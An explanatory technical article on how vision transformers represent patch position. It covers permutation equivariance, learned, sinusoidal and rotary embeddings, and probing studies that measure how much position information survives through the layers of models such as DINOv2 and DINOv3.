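# How vision transformers represent spatial position and patch location

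## Patches, attention and the need for a position signal

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that this design could match the best convolutional networks at image classification, given enough training images. ViTs have since become the usual first stage of systems that segment images, estimate depth or answer questions about a picture. Attention, the central operation in a ViT, takes no account of the order of its inputs, so the network needs a separate signal for where each patch lies. Designers can supply this signal in several ways.

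### One image through ViT-B/16

Many studies of position use ViT-B/16, the "Base" size of the model with patches 16 pixels on a side, or a close relative. ViT-B/16 takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and divides it into a grid of 14 rows and 14 columns, or 196 patches. Each patch has 16×16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers. The network flattens these into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to produce the patch token, a new vector that also has 768 numbers. The two counts match only by coincidence; ViT-L/16, the next size up, turns the same pixel values into 1,024 numbers. The network uses the same matrix for all 196 patches, so a square of plain blue sky produces the same token whether it comes from the top row or the bottom.

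The network places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. It does not correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned values for every image. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network, and the classifier uses only its final value. Some newer models also add a few tokens called registers, which do not correspond to patches either and serve as working space.

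The 197 tokens then go through 12 blocks, each with two layers. The attention layer moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network with 3,072 hidden units, processes each token separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector, which is called the residual stream. Anything added early, including a position signal that arrives only at the input, stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

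Very little of the ViT's design is specific to images. Every layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so the image's two-dimensional layout is built into the whole architecture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that they build this layout into the ViT by hand only when they cut the image into patches and when they stretch the position signal to fit an image of a different size. Even the position vectors start training with no information about which patches are neighbours.

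### Why shuffling the patches changes nothing

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in 2017, and vision transformers use its definition of attention unchanged. Three learned matrices map each token's vector to a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query with every token's key, including its own, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key. A softmax then exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output for token *i* is the weighted average of all the values. Each layer of ViT-B runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 64 numbers. A final matrix combines the 12 results into one vector of 768 numbers.

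This computation does not treat *i* or *j* as locations. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the tokens, and let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of any matrix it multiplies from the left. Let Q, K and V be the queries, keys and values, and let S = QKᵀ/√d be the scores.

Shuffled input: PX gives queries PQ, keys PK and values PV.

Scores: (PQ)(PK)ᵀ/√d = P S Pᵀ.

Weights: softmax(P S Pᵀ) = P softmax(S) Pᵀ, because softmax treats each row on its own.

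Output: P softmax(S) Pᵀ · PV = P softmax(S) V, because PᵀP is the identity.

If the input tokens are reordered, self-attention produces the same outputs in the new order. This property is called permutation equivariance. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) states it as a proposition, and the appendix of *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) follows the same steps. The rest of each block handles each token separately, so the property holds for the whole stack of 12 blocks.

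Shuffling the patches does not change the class token's output at all, because the class token keeps its own place and its output is an average over the same patches with the same weights. Without a position signal, a portrait would get the same class scores as a copy cut into 196 square patches and reassembled at random. Two patches with identical pixels would also keep identical tokens through every block, however far apart they were in the image.

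Flattening preserves the layout *inside* a patch, since each of the 256 pixels has its own entries in the list. A patch showing the left edge of a cup differs from one showing the right edge. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, therefore count patch content as a possible source of directional information, separate from any position signal.

Shuffling can mean two things. One is changing the order in which the patches enter the network, for instance column by column or in a spiral, while each patch keeps a position vector for its true place. Kutscher and colleagues trained ViTs on several such orders and found the same accuracy each time, as expected from the algebra. The other is moving the patch contents while the position signals stay where they were, which gives the network a scrambled picture. Researchers use this second kind of shuffling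 in the patch-shuffling test to separate position from content.

The proof assumes that every token attends to every other. Language models that generate text mask out later words, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proves that such masked attention is not permutation-equivariant, because the mask carries some information about order. A standard ViT has no mask, but some recent encoders restrict most of their attention layers to local windows, and the division into windows carries a little spatial information.

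### Three families of position signal

Absolute embeddings assign each grid position a vector, either learned or computed from sines and cosines. The network adds this vector to the patch token once, before the first block. Relative methods adjust attention between two patches according to their offset. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer, without adding anything to the tokens. The rotation angles depend on each patch's row and column, so the attention score for two patches depends on their offset.

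The families break the symmetry to different degrees. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) gives proofs that attention with absolute position vectors loses both the indifference to shuffling and any guarantee about shifts, whereas relative attention keeps the second: move the content over by one cell and the outputs move with it. (On a finite image this can only hold away from the border.)

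Learned absolute embeddings came first and are still common. *ViT Registers and Fractal ViT* (2026) names OpenCLIP, DeiT-III and DINOv2 as models that use them. Google DeepMind's encoder family *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) also uses them. It keeps the architecture of the first SigLIP so that existing users can swap in the new weights, and it resizes the learned grid when an image needs a different one. Meta's *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned vectors of DINOv2 with a variant of RoPE.

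Vision-language models, which pass the output of a ViT to a language model, now often use both learned absolute embeddings and rotary embeddings (RoPE). Among the three series that Cui and colleagues examine, Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses RoPE, InternVL3's uses learned absolute embeddings, and Qwen3-VL's uses both. Part of the reason is that some encoders are built from earlier ones that already have learned embeddings. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model's encoder starts from trained SigLIP 2 weights, which include learned embeddings, and the developers add RoPE to handle images of varying size. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same procedure with an older SigLIP model. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026), the vision encoders of Gemma 4 also combine the two. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder.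 It projects raw patches directly into the language model and adds position vectors computed from their coordinates.

These hybrids make it harder to apply the research to current systems, because much of what is known about position inside ViTs comes from models with one kind of signal. For example, *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) compares four absolute models with four rotary ones and includes only one hybrid.

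### Training objectives

Two ViTs with the same architecture and position signal can use that signal differently if they were trained on different tasks. Four kinds of training task come up repeatedly.

In supervised classification, the network learns to predict the category label that people have given each image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained this way on datasets ranging from ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, to a private set of 303 million images. The loss depends only on the final class token, so training does not directly reward the final patch tokens for describing their own part of the image or recording where that part was.

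CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on images and their captions. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) summarises the objective as pulling matching images and captions together and pushing mismatches apart. SigLIP uses a different loss, which classifies each image-text pair in the batch separately as matching or not. In both cases, the pressure to represent location comes from the captions, so it depends on how often they describe where things are.

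DINO stands for "self distillation with no labels" (*What DINO saw*, 2026). The method uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The student receives a small crop of an image and is trained to reproduce the teacher's output for a larger view. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a loss on individual patches, which trains the student to match the teacher's features for patches that were hidden from the student. Each crop has its own grid, so a patch's row and column describe its position in the crop and give little information about its position in the original photograph.

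The fourth task is masked prediction. Its best-known form, the masked autoencoder (MAE), hides part of the image and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. The network needs a position signal for this task because the same vector stands in for every hidden patch. Without that signal, the algebra above implies that these identical inputs would give identical outputs, so the network would have to fill every gap with the same content.

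Training recipes often combine several objectives. SigLIP 2 starts with image-text matching and captioning, then adds self-distillation and masked prediction for the last fifth of training. A difference between two public models may therefore come from the position signal, the objectives, the data or some combination, and comparing the finished models will not show which is responsible.

### Probes, ablations, patching and sparse autoencoders

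A linear probe is the simplest way to look for position inside a network. The researcher freezes the network, runs many images through it and records the hidden states at some layer, then trains a linear classifier or regression to predict each patch's location from its vector. Guessing is right about 0.5% of the time when there are 196 cells to choose from, and about 7% when there are 14 rows. A coordinate probe predicts row and column as numbers and is scored by R², the share of their variation that the prediction accounts for. If a probe does much better than chance on new images, the hidden states contain position information that a linear map can extract. That information may not come from the position signal, because sky tends to be at the top of photographs and a probe can partly predict the row from content alone.

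Ablation removes part of a network's computation and measures how much performance drops. A researcher may set a head's output to zero, erase one direction from the hidden states, or switch off the rotations in a model with rotary position embeddings. These changes produce internal states that did not occur in training, and almost any disturbance can lower accuracy, so much depends on the control. When Mannes and colleagues delete a set of features linked to position, they also delete random sets of the same size for comparison.

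Activation patching runs the same network on two inputs, such as an image and its mirror image, and replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Cui and colleagues explain that copying a state from the altered run into the original tests whether the original state was necessary for the answer, while copying the original state into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. In their own version, they leave the pixels unchanged and give each patch the column number it would have in the flipped image. If the model then answers as it does for a real flip, the column numbers were sufficient to produce that answer. Patching can also test finer distinctions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses swaps on pictures of coloured squares, designed so that an encoder that stores the squares'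 order would lead to a different answer from one that stores their coordinates.

These methods all need units to act on, but a single entry of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network meant to find better units by learning to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the ViT-B models of Mannes and colleagues, the dictionary has 3,840 entries for a vector of 768 numbers. A feature that is active only for patches in the third row would be a candidate for a row code, which a researcher could then delete or move to another patch. The SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, so researchers have to measure the effect of such an edit against the unedited reconstruction as well as the untouched network.

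### Information that can be read and information the model uses

A linear probe tests whether a linear map can recover a patch's location from the hidden state, not whether the network's later layers use that location. An absolute position embedding enters the residual stream at the input, and every later layer only adds to that stream, so a trace of the embedding may still be there at block 12. A probe at that depth could identify each patch's cell correctly even if no layer after the third had used the embedding. To show that the network uses position information, researchers have to change that information and check that the output changes more than it would after an equally large but irrelevant edit.

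Negative results need similar care. If a linear probe performs at chance, the location may still be encoded nonlinearly. When editing one source of position doesn't change the answer, Cui and colleagues conclude only that they detect no use of that source while the others remain intact. That source might still be able to carry the information if it were the only one left.

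## What learned, sinusoidal and rotary embeddings encode

Researchers can work out much about a position signal without running the network on any images. Sinusoidal and rotary signals follow formulas that determine in advance how the signals for any two patches compare. Learned embeddings have no formula, but researchers can inspect the trained vectors in the model's weights.

### Learned embeddings

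ViT-B/16 has 197 position vectors, one for each patch and one for the class token. Each has 768 numbers, so together they account for about 151,000 of the model's 86 million parameters. The patches are numbered from left to right and top to bottom. The numbering doesn't show that patch 15 is directly below patch 1, so the vectors can reflect the two-dimensional grid only through training.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues looked for spatial structure in the learned position embeddings of ViT-L/32, whose 32-pixel patches form a grid of 7 rows and 7 columns. For each position, they mapped the cosine similarity between its vector and all the others. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means that they point the same way. Nearby positions tend to have similar vectors, and so do positions in the same row or column. On larger grids, a wave-like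 pattern sometimes appears too. We would expect the row and column structure if each vector were roughly the sum of a row code and a column code, because patches in the same row would then share a row code.

The exact pattern varies with the training settings, so the map of one checkpoint is not a property of learned embeddings in general.

The same paper tests how much the form of the signal matters. The researchers trained ViT-B/16 with different signals and measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier fitted to frozen features from five labelled images per class. The standard 1D version learns a separate vector for each patch number. The 2D version learns a half-length vector for each column and each row, then concatenates the two for each patch. The relative version learns a vector for each offset between patches and uses these as extra keys, which adds a position-dependent amount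 to each attention score. For the absolute versions (1D and 2D), the researchers also tried adding position vectors at the start of every layer, using either separate vectors for each layer or one shared set.

| Position signal | Added at the input | Every layer, separate | Every layer, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | – | – |
| 1D learned | 64.21% | 63.96% | 64.29% |
| 2D learned | 64.00% | 64.05% | 64.02% |
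| Relative (applied in attention) | 64.03% | – | – |

Leaving out position information lowers the score by almost three points. The versions with a position signal all score within about a third of a point of each other. With gaps that small, a single score per setting and no repeated runs, their ranking is little evidence that one is better than another.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that the form matters so little because the network works on patches rather than pixels. A 14×14 grid is small enough that the network can easily learn its layout from any of these signals. They add that the similarity maps explain why the 2D version brings no gain, since the 1D vectors learn the grid structure anyway.

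A model that treats the image as an unordered bag of patches still reaches 61% in this ablation, so the task depends only weakly on location and may not be sensitive enough to distinguish one good position signal from another. The ablation also does not test the two-dimensional relative signals that later models use. Its relative version measures offsets along the one-dimensional reading order, where an offset of 13 can mean either "one row down and one column left" or "the far end of the same row".

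### Sinusoidal embeddings

A sinusoidal embedding replaces the learned vectors with a fixed formula. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, give the two-dimensional version. For a patch in row r and column c, each frequency ω contributes four entries to the vector:

sin(ωc), cos(ωc), sin(ωr), cos(ωr)

A vector of 768 numbers can hold 192 frequencies, ω_t = 10000^(−t/192) for t = 0 to 191, which range from 1 radian per patch down to about 0.0001.

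The dot product of two such vectors has a simple form. For patches i and j, each frequency contributes sin(ωc_i)·sin(ωc_j) + cos(ωc_i)·cos(ωc_j) from the columns, which by the standard identity equals cos(ω(c_j − c_i)). The rows work in the same way. With Δc and Δr for the column and row offsets:

p_i · p_j = Σ_t cos(ω_t Δc) + Σ_t cos(ω_t Δr)

The sum depends only on the offsets, not on the positions themselves. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), an overview of work on language models, lists the one-dimensional case among the known properties of sinusoidal embeddings. The sum also produces a cross like the one in the learned maps, because a patch in the same row has Δr = 0, which keeps the second sum at its maximum.

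On a ViT's grid, this similarity falls off slowly. The 192 cosines for one axis average about 0.97 at an offset of one patch and about 0.66 at an offset of 13, the full width of the grid. This is because the base of 10,000 comes from language models, which handle much longer sequences, and nearly half of the frequencies turn by less than a tenth of a radian across 14 patches. The cosine is also the same for offsets of +3 and −3, so the plain dot product cannot distinguish left from right.

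Direction becomes available through a second property. Shifting a position by δ columns changes each sine and cosine pair as follows:

sin(ω(c + δ)) = cos(ωδ)·sin(ωc) + sin(ωδ)·cos(ωc)

cos(ω(c + δ)) = −sin(ωδ)·sin(ωc) + cos(ωδ)·cos(ωc)

The coefficients depend on δ but not on c, so a single matrix moves every position vector by the same number of columns. This works only if the embedding has both the sine and the cosine, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) points out. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook that credits the observation to the original transformer paper, concludes that a transformer should easily learn attention by relative position.

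The learned query and key matrices could make use of this property. If their product contains the shift matrix for one column to the left, the position part of the score is highest for the patch immediately to the left of the query. A ViT-B head can only approximate this, because its 64 dimensions are enough for 32 sine and cosine pairs, while the embedding contains 384. The matrices also need not take this form. *Position Encoding in Transformers* notes that the original transformer does not use the plain dot product of position vectors as its score, so the model still has to learn to use the structure.

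### Rotary encoding

Rotary encoding makes the attention score depend directly on the offset between patches. The axial form, the usual one for images, splits a head's 64-number query and key into 32 pairs each. It rotates sixteen of the pairs, each in its own plane, by angles proportional to the patch's column, and the other sixteen by angles proportional to its row.

Heo and colleagues use the frequencies θ_t = 100^(−t/16) for t = 0 to 15. The fastest plane rotates by 1 radian (57 degrees) per patch, the plane at t = 8 by 0.1 radians, and the slowest by about 0.013. Language models use a base of 10,000. Its square root, 100, is a natural choice for images because a square grid of N patches has only √N rows and √N columns.

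Take one column plane with frequency θ, and let R(a) be the matrix that rotates a pair of numbers by the angle a.

Rotated query: R(θc_i) q. Rotated key: R(θc_j) k.

Their product: qᵀ R(θc_i)ᵀ R(θc_j) k = qᵀ R(θΔc) k, because transposing a rotation reverses it and successive angles add.

Written out: (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂)·cos(θΔc) + (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂)·sin(θΔc).

The last line depends on the two columns only through their difference. It equals |q||k|·cos(θΔc + φ), where φ is the angle from the unrotated query to the unrotated key. Patch content sets the height of this cosine wave and where it peaks, while θ sets how quickly it changes with distance. Heo and colleagues note that the query and key matrices can already produce any φ, so the method needs no extra parameters to set it.

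In the simplest case, the query and key are identical in this plane and have length 1. The contribution to the score is then just cos(θΔc):

| Column offset | Fast plane (θ = 1) | Middle plane (θ = 0.1) | Slowest plane (θ = 0.013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.955 | 0.999 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.997 |
| 13 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.985 |

Rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance only in some cases, though it is commonly described as doing so in general. *Untwisting RoPE* (2026), a study of image-generating transformers, finds a decay that is steep in the fast planes and very gradual in the slow ones. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that the decay is not guaranteed. It fails, for instance, when queries and keys are random Gaussian vectors. The paper also constructs queries and keys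 whose attention peaks at any chosen distance. According to van de Geijn, Lüddecke and colleagues (2025), in *A Circular Argument*, the original claim of decay holds only when the query and key are the same, as in the table above. With a different φ, the peak moves away from zero.

### Fast and slow planes

The fast plane clearly separates a patch from its neighbour because its value drops from 1 to 0.54 over one step. But at an offset of six its value is almost back to 1, so this plane alone would not clearly separate a patch six columns away from one close by. The middle plane's value barely changes over a single step but keeps falling across the whole grid.

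Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, formalize this trade-off between coverage and resolution for language models. They define the field of a plane with frequency θ as π/θ, the distance over which the cosine keeps falling, so that each offset has a distinct value. The field is about 3 patches for θ = 1 and 31 for θ = 0.1. The smallest offset that a plane can resolve is also proportional to 1/θ, so wider coverage means coarser resolution. They prove that if the relevant information lies within a distance W, the most useful frequency among those whose field covers W is π/W.

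The prediction was tested by training a two-layer, attention-only network on synthetic sequences made of blocks whose tokens share a hidden value. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the network used lower frequencies, roughly equal to 3.02 divided by the block length, where the predicted constant is π. In a ViT with 14 columns, the largest offset is 13, so the matching frequency is π/13, or about 0.24. Eleven of the sixteen planes per axis rotate more slowly than that and cover the whole width without ambiguity, and the five faster planes are left for finer distinctions.

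Useful rotation frequencies also have an upper limit. Patches sit at whole-number positions, so adding a full turn per patch to a plane's frequency leaves every angle unchanged. Jin, Kim and Ye (2026) point out in *Mind the Band* that any frequency above half a turn per patch therefore duplicates a slower one. The standard maximum of 1 radian per patch is about 0.16 turns, well below this limit.

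Their own experiments use transformers that combine several camera views, where positions can fall between patch centres and higher frequencies carry new information. They tested three encodings of this kind. When they narrowed the frequency range so that the fastest frequency was only three times the slowest, neighbouring patches received almost the same rotation, the generated views became blurred, and image quality fell by 0.6 to 1.2 decibels. This is direct evidence that fast planes supply local detail, though in a task ViTs don't usually perform.

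Some researchers argue that the fast-rotating planes encode position and the slow ones encode meaning. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* finds this division in Gemma, a language model, where heads that attend to a fixed relative position rely on high frequencies. In image generators, *Untwisting RoPE* reports that weakening the high-frequency part of the keys shifts attention from patches in the matching position to patches with matching content, such as a cat's ear elsewhere in the picture.

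Wu and colleagues object that a low-frequency plane still varies with distance, only gradually. For a ViT, both views are partly right. The slowest plane loses 1.5% of its value across a 14-patch grid, so at that size it compares content almost as if it did not rotate. The plane with frequency 0.1 is also slow compared with the fastest, but its value falls from 1 to 0.27 over the same width, so it carries plenty of information about position.

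### Mixed frequencies and diagonal directions

In axial rotary embeddings, each plane rotates by an angle that depends on either the patch's row r or its column c. For a given query and key, the score is therefore a function of the column offset plus a function of the row offset, f(Δc) + g(Δr). van de Geijn and colleagues show that this produces grid-like attention patterns that favour horizontal and vertical relationships. Rotating one plane by θ(r + c) would not solve the problem, because all patches with the same r + c would get the same angle.

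Suppose all the keys have the same content and a head scores the patch at offset (a, b) as f(a) + g(b). The head cannot score both of the diagonal patches at (1, 1) and (2, 2) above both of the patches at (1, 2) and (2, 1), because each pair's scores add up to f(1) + g(1) + f(2) + g(2).

Heo and colleagues remove the restriction by giving each plane two frequencies and turning it by θ_c·c + θ_r·r. Its contribution to the score becomes:

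|q||k|·cos(θ_c Δc + θ_r Δr + φ)

This is a wave that can run across the grid in any direction. With θ_c = 1, θ_r = −1 and φ = 0, its value is 1 along the diagonal where the row and column offsets are equal, and 0.54 one step to either side. Setting either frequency to zero gives an axial plane. In RoPE-Mixed, the network learns both frequencies for every plane, separately in each head and layer, which adds only about 0.01% to ViT-B's parameters.

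To compare axial and mixed frequencies, Heo and colleagues tried to reconstruct a two-dimensional pattern marking a single point, using only the frequencies available to one head. The axial frequencies left streaks along rows and columns. The mixed frequencies, taken from a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, located the point more sharply. This test measures what the frequencies can express, but not how much of that capacity a head uses.

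Van de Geijn and colleagues prove that if horizontal and vertical rotations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, the scheme is equivalent to rotary encoding with mixed frequencies, even if it rotates many dimensions together. A score that depends only on offsets requires rotations that commute, so more elaborate schemes must either let the score depend on more than offsets or be equivalent to the mixed form with different parameters.

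### Relative bias tables and ALiBi

A more direct way to use offsets is to add a number to the attention score before the softmax. In a relative bias table, each head learns one number for every possible pair of row and column offsets, which makes 27 × 27 = 729 numbers for a 14×14 grid. Swin Transformer, a ViT variant that computes attention within local windows, uses such tables. A table can hold any pattern, including diagonals. Its drawback, according to Heo and colleagues, is that the number is added after the query and key have been multiplied, so it cannot affect how they match. The number for "one patch to the left" is the same for every query, whereas in rotary encoding the effect of an offset depends on the content of both patches.

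An earlier method by Shaw and colleagues lies between the two. *Position Encoding in Transformers* explains that this method learns a vector for each offset and adds it to the key, so how much the offset counts depends on the query's content.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which Press, Smith and Lewis developed for language models, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. The penalty grows at a fixed rate for each head, so there is no table to learn. Unlike rotary encoding, ALiBi always gives nearer tokens higher scores when content is equal.

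### Four terms in an attention score

With additive embeddings, content and position enter the same vector, and the attention score mixes them. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, separate the parts by multiplying out the score. Let x be a patch's content vector, p its position vector, and M = W_Qᵀ W_K the product of the query and key matrices. Then, leaving out the division by √d:

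(x_i + p_i)ᵀ M (x_j + p_j) = x_iᵀMx_j + x_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMx_j + p_iᵀMp_j

- x_iᵀMx_j compares content with content, for example one patch of fur with another.
- x_iᵀMp_j lets the content of the query favour certain places. A patch of sky could attend to the bottom of the image.
- p_iᵀMx_j lets the query's location favour certain content.
- p_iᵀMp_j depends on the two locations alone and is the same for every image.

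The fourth term is the basis of what Shi and colleagues call an implicit spatial kernel, a learned pattern of how strongly each location attends to every other location before image content is taken into account. To isolate it, they assume that content features average to zero over patches and images. Because p_j is fixed, x_iᵀMp_j then also averages to zero, and the third term does so for the same reason. This leaves p_iᵀMp_j, plus a bias if the model has one, as the average effect of position on the score.

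For absolute embeddings, this kernel can depend on where both patches are. For example, a head could attend to each patch's left-hand neighbour in the top half of the image and behave differently in the bottom half. Relative biases and rotary encoding make the kernel depend only on the offset. For a rotary plane, Shi and colleagues further assume that matching entries of the query and key have the same average product λ and that products of non-matching entries average to zero. The plane's expected contribution is then λ·cos(θΔ). Summing over the planes gives a weighted version of the sum of cosines from the sinusoidal case, with weights that depend on the trained model.

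Shi and colleagues present the kernel as a diagnostic tool, not an exact equivalent of attention, and the zero-mean assumption is rough. They justify it partly by LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each attention layer. But LayerNorm centres the entries within a single token, which does not make each entry average to zero over many images. It also acts on the sum of content and position, and rescales each token by an amount that depends on both. Even with a zero mean, the first term, x_iᵀMx_j, can have an average that varies with distance because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, although the term contains no position vector.

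In the rotary version, assuming that the average products of non-matching entries are zero eliminates the sine term, so the remaining kernel is symmetric, with each plane's peak or trough at zero offset. A head that consistently attends to the patch on its left depends on the sine term. The kernel therefore gives a reasonable first picture of a head's spatial preference but shows the direction of that preference poorly.

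### What the weights alone cannot show

The similarity maps of learned embeddings use the plain dot product, but each attention head compares position vectors through its own matrix M, which can amplify some directions and ignore others. One can compute this comparison, p_iᵀMp_j, for each head in the first block, where the position vectors have just entered the residual stream. The same calculation in the tenth block assumes that the position vectors are unchanged, even though nine blocks have added their output to every token.

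A model with fixed rotary frequencies has no learned position vectors to inspect, because training doesn't change the rotations. It changes only the queries and keys, which depend on the input. To find out which frequencies matter in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wu and colleagues had to run it on text and measure how strongly each one contributed to the attention scores. Before training, the contributions were nearly uniform. After training, a limited range of low frequencies dominated, and the pattern was similar on general instructions and mathematics problems.

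Learned frequencies can be read from the trained weights, but they are hard to interpret. Van de Geijn and colleagues trained small ViTs on ImageNet with several rotary variants and found lower frequencies in the later layers, along with a cluster of frequencies near zero. This could mean that later layers need less information about position, but the researchers caution that the trend towards low frequencies might be an artefact of how training signals travel back through the network.

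Trained rotary models can represent absolute location even though rotary scores depend only on offsets, so an embedding's formula can be misleading about what a model represents. Mannes and colleagues can read rows and columns from the hidden states of these models, which obtain them largely from the edge of the image.

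## Reading a patch's location from hidden layers

The weights and formulas show which position signal enters a vision transformer, but not how much of it remains ten blocks later. To measure this, researchers train a separate linear probe on the hidden states at each depth. Results from one kind of probe suggest that DINOv2 loses most of its position information in its last few layers, while another kind can still recover each patch's coordinates fairly accurately from the final features. Both results are probably right, because the probes are trained on different tasks and different data.

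### The patch-shuffling test

The patch-shuffling test removes the clues to location that a photograph's content gives, such as sky at the top. Mannes and colleagues run it as follows:

1. The network converts the image into 196 patch tokens as usual.
2. The researchers put the tokens in a random order, so the first place in the sequence might hold a patch from the middle of the picture.
3. The position signal stays with the places in the sequence. In an absolute model, the first place still receives the vector for the top-left corner. In a rotary model, its queries and keys still turn by the angles for that corner.
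4. The network processes the scrambled picture, and the probe has to name each token's new place.

As a control, they also set the position embeddings to zero. The exact-position probe then scores 0.5–0.6% on the four absolute models, where guessing gives 0.5%, so its accuracy on the intact models comes from the position embeddings.

The scrambled pictures in this test are unlike anything the network was trained on, and they contain few of the intact objects whose parts attention normally links. Position information may therefore fade at a different rate when the network processes an ordinary photograph.

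### Naming the exact cell

The table gives the accuracy of exact-position probes on shuffled images for four ViT-B/16 models with absolute embeddings. Mannes and colleagues trained the probes on 1,000 ImageNet images and scored them on held-out tokens. Blocks count from 0, and each score is for the hidden state entering a block, so the last row gives accuracy before the final block runs.

| Entering block | Supervised | AugReg | SAM | DINO |
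|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 69.2% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 93.5% | 98.6% | 84.4% |
| 6 | 44.7% | 86.3% | 97.5% | 79.7% |
| 7 | 32.1% | 76.5% | 96.1% | 75.7% |
| 8 | 26.8% | 66.9% | 94.4% | 72.9% |
| 9 | 21.5% | 57.1% | 93.2% | 70.4% |
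| 10 | 15.9% | 47.1% | 92.1% | 69.6% |
| 11 | 8.1% | 35.3% | 91.3% | 68.8% |

The first three models all learned to classify images from labels. "Supervised" is Google's original ViT, trained on the large ImageNet-21k dataset and then on ImageNet-1k. AugReg and SAM saw only ImageNet-1k. SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes. (Meta's segmentation model Segment Anything has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.)

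These three models keep very different amounts of exact position information, from 8.1% to 91.3% at block 11. Their classification accuracy is similar, at 81.2% for the supervised model, 78.6% for AugReg and 81.0% for SAM. So a model can classify well whether it loses most of its exact position information or keeps almost all of it. We can't tell from this comparison why SAM keeps so much, because the models differ in training data and augmentation as well as training method.

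DINO's low score at block 0 is odd because the network has just added the position vectors, so none of the position information can be missing yet. The probe probably struggles to separate the position vector from the patch content it was added to, and the first two blocks probably make this easier. The probe's training may also contribute. With another training schedule, the score for DINO at block 2 was 99.9% instead of 96.6%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

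The later decline in probe accuracy is also ambiguous, because the score would look the same whether a layer cancels the position signal or new content makes that signal harder to detect.

In rotary models, by contrast, nothing marks a patch's position at block 0, so attention has to build up that information. By block 4, the exact-position probe scores 31.9% on DINOv3 ViT-B and between 15.6% and 31.6% on three rotary classifiers.

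Those figures understate how well a linear probe could locate a patch. On DINOv3 at the same block, a probe that predicts only the row is right 75.4% of the time, and one that predicts only the column is right 77.2% of the time. Together, their errors cover at most 24.6% + 22.8% = 47.4% of patches, so both are right on at least 52.6%. A 196-way linear probe could match that by adding the row and column scores for each cell. The 20-point gap could come from measuring the accuracies in separate runs, but it more likely arises because the 196-way probe has far fewer training examples for each position.

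Accuracy also varies widely across the image. At block 4, the row and column probes are right for 95–100% of patches on the edge of the image but only 14–56% at the centre, depending on the model. This makes sense for an encoding that supplies only offsets, because a patch on the left edge is distinguished by having no neighbours to its left, while patches near the middle have similar surroundings. DINOv3 keeps most of its position information between blocks 6 and 9, where the column probe's accuracy falls from 83.9% to 78.7%.

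### The late drop in DINOv2

Two other studies probe DINOv2 on unshuffled ImageNet photographs. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compares DINOv2-B with a supervised ViT-B/16, using 5,000 images. In the early layers of both models, patch location can be decoded almost perfectly. Accuracy is much higher for DINOv2 in layers 5 to 8, but it falls to about 20% for both models in the deepest layers.

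Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained position classifiers on DINOv2-B with a million images and found much the same curve. The classifiers can recover a patch's exact cell up to layer 8, after which their accuracy falls sharply. The class token and the four register tokens remain identifiable through the final layer, which is less surprising because each starts from its own learned vector, with no patch content added.

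The 20% for the supervised ViT is higher than the 8.1% in the shuffled test. Photographs give the probe extra clues from their content, which would raise the score, but the two studies also use different checkpoints and read from different points in the network. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* also scores its probe on all the tokens, including those used to train it, and describes no separate test set.

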